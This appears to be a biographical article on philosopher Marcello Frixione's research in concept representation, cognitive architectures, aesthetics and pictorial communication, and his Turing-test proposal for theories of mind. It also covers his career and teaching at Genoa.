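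The check also depends on the quality of the ontology. Animal in Context lacked the necessary facts about whales, so the whale passed. OpenCyc wrongly classed dolphins as fish, so "dolphin" passed as the answer to "An intelligent grey fish". The team reported only one correction, the whale shark, although Animal in Context made two correct answers more specific. But an ontology alone could hardly categorise such descriptions at all, which was Frixione and Lieto's original complaint.

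A later system, DUAL-PECCS, added exemplars. *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (Lieto 2019) describes the system's entry for "dog", which combines a prototype, individual dogs such as Lassie, and the place of dogs in the animal kingdom. If something is similar enough to a stored exemplar, the system uses the exemplar instead of the prototype, as people do in experiments. Lieto also proposed adding the third kind of representation, small theories, because people judge that a dog made up to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

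### A common language for representations

Frixione wrote the 2017 paper with the polka-dot zebra example with Chella and Lieto, his two main collaborators of these years. In the robots, a conceptual space had linked sensor data to language. Lieto and colleagues argued that such a space could be a *lingua franca*, a common language, for the different representations in any cognitive architecture.

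It would give symbolic systems a way to represent typicality, which logic lacks, and make the workings of neural networks easier to interpret. Their example was the radial basis function network, in which each unit responds most strongly to inputs near a certain point. A person can read that point as a prototype and the response as a degree of similarity to it. A chimera with a lion's body and a goat's head would lie about equally far from "lion" and "goat", which would be hard to see from the network's weights alone.

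They made a similar case for diagrams. If B is to the right of A and C is to the right of B, then C is normally to the right of A. Around a small table this can fail, because C may be sitting opposite A. Stating all such exceptions as rules would be laborious, but they are obvious from a layout of the seats. A conceptual space can hold the layout, and it can also represent change. An object whose properties change traces a path through the space, and if it disappears behind something, a system can identify it afterwards by continuing the path. This is a practical way to keep track of an individual whose properties change, a problem close to Frixione's first one.

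Lieto and colleagues themselves raised the objection that newer hybrids of neural networks and symbols, including work with the ACT-R architecture, could already combine concepts to a limited extent and could be made compatible with typicality effects. They accepted that these methods handle that problem equally well, but replied that conceptual spaces also cover diagrams, on which the hybrids had made little progress. This was a large concession, since combining typical features was the main advantage they had claimed.

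They set aside the harder question of where the dimensions come from. They noted that word embeddings, which programs learn from large amounts of text, also place similar words close together, but that their individual dimensions are essentially meaningless. A conceptual space is easy to interpret because its dimensions are familiar qualities such as temperature or brightness. A space learned from data may not have such dimensions, and there is a limit to how much people can build by hand. The radial basis function network is also a favourable example, because its units already work like prototypes.

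### What the Standard Model of the Mind lacked

In the same year John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "Standard Model of the Mind", a common framework for research on minds and intelligent machines. They started from three cognitive architectures, SOAR, ACT-R and Sigma. In *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Chella, Frixione and Lieto replied that all three architectures had too little knowledge and too few kinds of it.

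The shortage arose because researchers usually gave an architecture only the facts it needed for a particular task. Some had connected ACT-R to large ontologies such as Cyc, but these contain mostly classical knowledge, so the second problem remained.

A whale has the typical features of a fish but is by definition a mammal. SOAR could store either description, but Chella and colleagues found no account of how it would reconcile them. ACT-R could categorise by prototypes or by exemplars, but the researcher had to choose one in advance. Sigma, the newest, could in principle handle approximate reasoning, but it could not combine typical features with strict definitions.

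Chella and colleagues concluded that any standard model should include a geometric level like a conceptual space. DUAL-PECCS shows that a conceptual space can work, but it doesn't rule out alternatives, and they acknowledged that ACT-R already had the components it needed, though nobody had fully used them. They also admitted that existing conceptual spaces were still much smaller than large ontologies such as OpenCyc, which had about 230,000 concepts.

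### Medicine and wine

Frixione also applied these ideas to particular subjects with the philosopher Cristina Amoretti, with whom he taught after moving to Genoa in 2011. His curriculum vitae lists "The Benefits of Prototypes: The Case of Medical Concepts" (2017), which the two wrote with Lieto. The team behind the 2014 system had already planned to try it on diagnosis, with a medical ontology as the logical component and typical symptoms in the conceptual space.

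This kind of division suits diseases. A laboratory can define influenza by the virus that causes it, but a doctor often has to recognise it by fever and a cough. Some patients with the virus have no fever, and other infections cause the same symptoms.

Amoretti and Frixione published "Representing Wine Concepts: A Hybrid Approach" in *Applied Ontology* in 2020. Wines also have strict definitions, some of them set by law. Barolo must be made from Nebbiolo grapes grown in a particular part of Piedmont. Drinkers also expect it to have firm tannins and smell of roses and tar, but the legal definition determines which wines are Barolo, even when a bottle from the right vineyards tastes odd or one from outside the area is a perfect imitation.

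## Professor at Genoa, 2011 to December 2026

Frixione did most of his work with Lieto and Amoretti after moving from Salerno to Genoa in 2011. He joined the Department of Antiquity, Philosophy and History as a full professor and kept teaching logic at Salerno until 2014.

According to his July 2021 curriculum vitae, Frixione was on the board of FINO, a doctoral programme run by a consortium of philosophers in north-western Italy, and on the scientific committee of Genoa's science festival. He had previously been vice-president of the Italian Society for Analytic Philosophy and a board member of the Italian Association for Cognitive Sciences.

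He became director of his department in 2018. He reviewed his first term in *Programma di candidatura alla carica di Direttore del DAFIST* (Frixione, 2021), written when he stood for a second. He wrote that the department had hired enough people to offset many retirements and that student numbers had held up through the pandemic. But it had only one computer technician, half of an administrative secretary's time, and rooms spread across four buildings, some of them dilapidated. He described the department's results in the 2011–2014 national research assessment, which covered years before he took over, as disastrous.

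He won the second term but resigned on 2 November 2023, about a year before it was due to end. No full professor had stood to replace him by the first deadline, so associate professors became eligible too. One of them, the archaeologist Silvia Pallecchi, took over on 13 December, according to a University of Genoa decree (2023), which gives no reason for his resignation.

### Art and the brain

In the year he moved, Frixione published "Art, the Brain, and Family Resemblances", a criticism of neuroaesthetics, which uses neuroscience to study how people make and respond to art. According to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* (2024), the field's central assumption is that neuroscience can help model how information passes between people through painting, dance, film and other media. A more ambitious hope is that neuroscience could define art by finding a brain response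 to all artworks and to nothing else.

The phrase "family resemblances" in the title comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that games have no single feature in common. Chess has a winner, for example, but throwing a ball against a wall does not. Games resemble one another the way relatives do, where some share a nose and others a walk. If art is like this, brain scans will not find a feature common to all art, because there is none.

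David Freedberg and Vittorio Gallese, whom Frixione cites, proposed in 2007 that viewers partly simulate in their own bodies the movements and feelings they see in a work of art. Someone looking at Michelangelo's unfinished *Slaves*, who seem to struggle out of the stone, may feel their own muscles tense. But a news photograph of a man trapped under rubble could have the same effect, and Marcel Duchamp's urinal probably does not. So this response may explain part of the power of the *Slaves*, but not what makes them art.

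The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum had objected to Wittgenstein's comparison in 1965. Relatives share ancestors, and a stranger who looks just like them is still not family. Artworks might likewise share something that nobody can see. George Dickie thought this was their standing in the art world, the network of artists, museums and public that treats certain objects as candidates for appreciation. These replies may save the idea of defining art, but they don't help neuroaesthetics, because a scan of a viewer's brain cannot reveal an object's history or social standing.

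None of this prevents neuroscientists from explaining why a particular painting moves people. The philosopher Alva Noë was harsher that year, complaining that the field had "failed to produce interesting or surprising results".

### Communicating with pictures

*Street Signs and Ikea Instruction Sheets* (Frixione and Lombardi, 2014) discusses another problem about images, which is that the same picture can convey different messages. A picture of a bicycle can mean that a shop sells bicycles, that a lane is for cyclists, or that people may park their bicycles there. Because nothing in the picture shows which message is intended, some philosophers have concluded that pictures can communicate only with the help of words.

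Frixione and Lombardi replied that words are often just as ambiguous. The Italian warning "Attenzione alla testa" literally means "Mind the head" and doesn't specify whose head. The English "Mind your head" could in theory refer to a head the reader has bought. Nobody takes it that way, because readers ask themselves why anyone would put up such a sign there.

The British philosopher Paul Grice had described this kind of reasoning in conversation. If someone invited to dinner says "I'm very tired", the host assumes the remark is relevant and infers that the guest would rather stay at home. Grice called such a message an implicature. Frixione and Lombardi extended the idea to pictures. A passer-by who sees a bicycle painted on a shop sign works out what the shopkeeper means in much the same way.

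In their example from furniture assembly, the instruction sheet shows the screws far too large in relation to the drawer. If the illustrator drew them to scale, they would be too small to tell apart by type. Two of Grice's maxims, to be truthful and to give enough information, therefore conflict. The illustrator gives up accuracy about size, and customers understand that the real screws are smaller.

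Frixione and Lombardi did not try to explain why a picture of a bicycle represents a bicycle. They also accepted that most communication with pictures relies on accompanying words or on conventions, which people may have learned through language. Negation is the hardest case. A picture of an empty street does not indicate that bicycles in particular are forbidden, so sign makers draw a bicycle and put a line through it. Frixione and Lombardi showed that ambiguity alone does not make pictures dependent on language, but pictures may still depend on it for messages like "no cycling". One of their examples, a silent film without captions, shows how much people can communicate without words or such signs.

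### Atmospheres

Frixione's interest in art continued in the research project "Atmospheres (ATMOS): What They Are and How They Are Grasped". He is the principal investigator of its Genoa unit. Elvira Di Bona of the University of Turin leads the project, which also has teams in Venice and Milan. Italy's ministry for universities and research awarded ATMOS about €230,000 for two years, in a funding line for project leaders under 40. The grant was part of a 2022 call financed by the European Union's recovery programme, NextGenerationEU.

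An atmosphere, in this sense, is what people notice when a room feels tense or a landscape feels peaceful. The philosophical problem is where to locate it. A landscape has no feelings, but its gloom is not simply the visitor's own mood, since a cheerful visitor can recognise that a place is gloomy. The University of Turin's *Atmospheres (ATMOS)* describes the project's hypothesis that an atmosphere belongs to an object but depends on both the object's surroundings and the person who experiences it. For example, the slam of a door can be sinister in an empty house but go unnoticed at a children's party.

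A second question is how people grasp atmospheres, and whether they literally perceive them. The project's opening example is Felix Mendelssohn's *Italian Symphony*, in which listeners are supposed to hear an Italian character whether or not they know the title. Robert Schumann's review of Mendelssohn's *Scottish Symphony* is an awkward case for this claim, because he mistook the work for the *Italian* and praised it for evoking Italy. His mistake is compatible with the hypothesis that atmospheres depend partly on the listener, but it suggests that much of what people think they hear in the notes can come from the title.

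### A Turing test for theories of the mind

Frixione's other main subject at Genoa was the method of cognitive science. In Alan Turing's imitation game, as Proudfoot (2024) describes it in *The Turing Test*, a human interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and with a computer pretending to be human, and tries to tell them apart. People usually treat the game as a test of whether the computer is intelligent. Frixione (2015), in *The turing test and the interface problem*, proposed using a form of it to check theories of the human mind.

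The interface problem is how everyday talk about minds relates to scientific explanations of them. In everyday terms, Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. A scientific explanation might include only nerve cells or steps in a computation, with nothing that corresponds to her belief. Frixione thought science would probably have to give up many everyday notions of this kind.

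Frixione cites two defenders of similar views. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory, which neuroscience may replace. The linguist Noam Chomsky doubted that science could use the ordinary idea that words refer to things. People say that London is polluted, and also that it could burn down, be rebuilt elsewhere and still be London, but no object that a physicist could study fits everything they say about it.

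If scientists abandon the everyday notions, their theory may fit all the laboratory data. But they can't easily tell whether it explains what people wanted to understand about belief or meaning, because it no longer contains those words.

Frixione's solution was for researchers to build a machine that simulates all or part of a cognitive system in the way the theory describes, and then have judges interact with it in a form of the Turing test. The judges would not need to know the theory. They could describe the machine in the words they use about each other, saying for instance that it had misunderstood a question or changed its mind. If those words fitted its behaviour as well as they fit a person's, the theory would match the everyday notions without mentioning them. Simulation would then, at least in principle, have put the explanation "back into the world of ordinary experience".

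Frixione also cites the philosopher Ned Block, who raised a famous objection to the Turing test. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every conversation, so it would pass the test just by looking up answers. Such a machine could never exist. If the interrogator can choose among just 1,000 remarks at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns can go 10⁶⁰ ways, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But an imaginary machine is enough for Block's argument, which is about what passing the test would prove.

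The objection is weaker against Frixione's proposal, because his researchers start from a theory of how people think, and nobody thinks that people work from such a list. A milder version still applies, because two rival theories might produce machines that converse equally well, and the judges could not tell which theory was right about human beings. Psychologists would need other evidence to decide between them, such as how long people take to do a task.

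A more serious worry is that people apply everyday mental words too freely. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. If such a simple program can seem to understand, then a judge's verdict that a machine understands is weak support for the theory behind the machine. A strict test, in which the judge compares the machine with a real person and tries to expose it, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

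Another standard criticism of the Turing test supports Frixione's position. Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too closely tied to human experience. An interrogator could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, and the answer would expose a machine that had not lived as people do. This is a defect in a test of intelligence in general, but an advantage in a test of theories about the human mind, which ought to predict such reactions.

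They ought to predict people's mistakes as well. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Frixione cites, most people judged that a woman with a history of political activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A machine that never made this mistake would simulate people less accurately because it would reason better than most of them.

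### Courses and textbooks

Frixione and Amoretti also cover mistakes in reasoning in a first-year philosophy course they began at the University of Genoa on 15 September 2026. The course has one module on logic and another on the philosophy of science. In the logic module, students learn to tell deductive arguments from other kinds and to translate simple sentences into logical notation, and then compare formal logic with ordinary reasoning. They read two chapters of Frixione's introductory book *Come ragioniamo* ("How We Reason").

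One topic in the module is how the interpretation of language affects reasoning. The classic experiment is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. To check it, a person must turn over the A and the 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people don't turn over the 7, and many turn over the 4, which cannot break the rule.

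People do much better when the rule is about what is allowed, such as a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. They see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Part of the difference may come from how people understand the instructions, not only from how they reason from them. In 2019 Frixione published a paper with Balostro and Domaneschi on language use and judgements of obligation in this task.

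He wrote three more textbooks with colleagues. *La computabilità* (2011), with Dario Palladino, is about which problems a computer can solve in principle. *Introduzione alle logiche modali* (2016), with Iaquinto and Vignolo, introduces the logics of necessity and possibility, which are closely related to the logic of belief he worked on in 1993. *Filosofia del linguaggio* (2018), with Vignolo, introduces the philosophy of language.

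His course on the philosophy of mind is due to start in February 2027. The University of Genoa lists its main topics as the relation between mind and body, how mental states can cause anything, how thoughts can be about things, and consciousness. Students also read a general introduction, either Jaegwon Kim's or the one by Di Francesco, Marraffa and Tomasetta.

### AI models and models of cognition

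Frixione teaches a third course in 2026/27, on cognitive science and the arts, with Enrico Terrone. It pairs topics in cognitive science with examples from art, such as Grice's theory with the interpretation of literature, and theories of emotion with design. Under connectionism, the University of Genoa's syllabus includes the point that "AI models are not necessarily models of cognition", with AI art as the example. In 2025/26 the university listed the same point with the recognition and generation of images by deep learning as the example.

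Engineers judge an AI model by how well it performs a task, whereas psychologists judge a model of cognition by whether it performs the task as people do. A pocket calculator always multiplies 7 by 8 correctly, but people take longer over 7 × 8 than over 2 × 3, and sometimes answer 48, which is 6 × 8. This suggests that they retrieve answers from memory and occasionally pick a neighbouring one. A good model of human arithmetic should make the same mistakes, even though they would make it unreliable for calculation.

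The same applies to pictures. Many image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it from the whole picture at each step. An image that looks like a painting is not evidence that painters work this way. The words "not necessarily" allow for exceptions. A neural network built for a practical purpose can be a good model of some part of human vision, but researchers have to show this by comparing its errors and other behaviour with people's.

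The distinction also limits what Frixione's version of the Turing test could show about today's chatbots. Language models converse fluently, but their developers trained them mainly to predict text and give useful answers, without starting from a theory of human thought. Their success therefore does not confirm such a theory, however human they seem to a judge.

The syllabus, for which he shares responsibility with Terrone, is Frixione's closest thing to a public comment on present-day AI. A search found no statement of his own on language models, the moral status of AI or AI risk, and nothing on machine consciousness that deals with current systems. It also found no publications after the 2020 paper on wine. dblp lists none either, but it covers computer science and would miss most work in philosophy.
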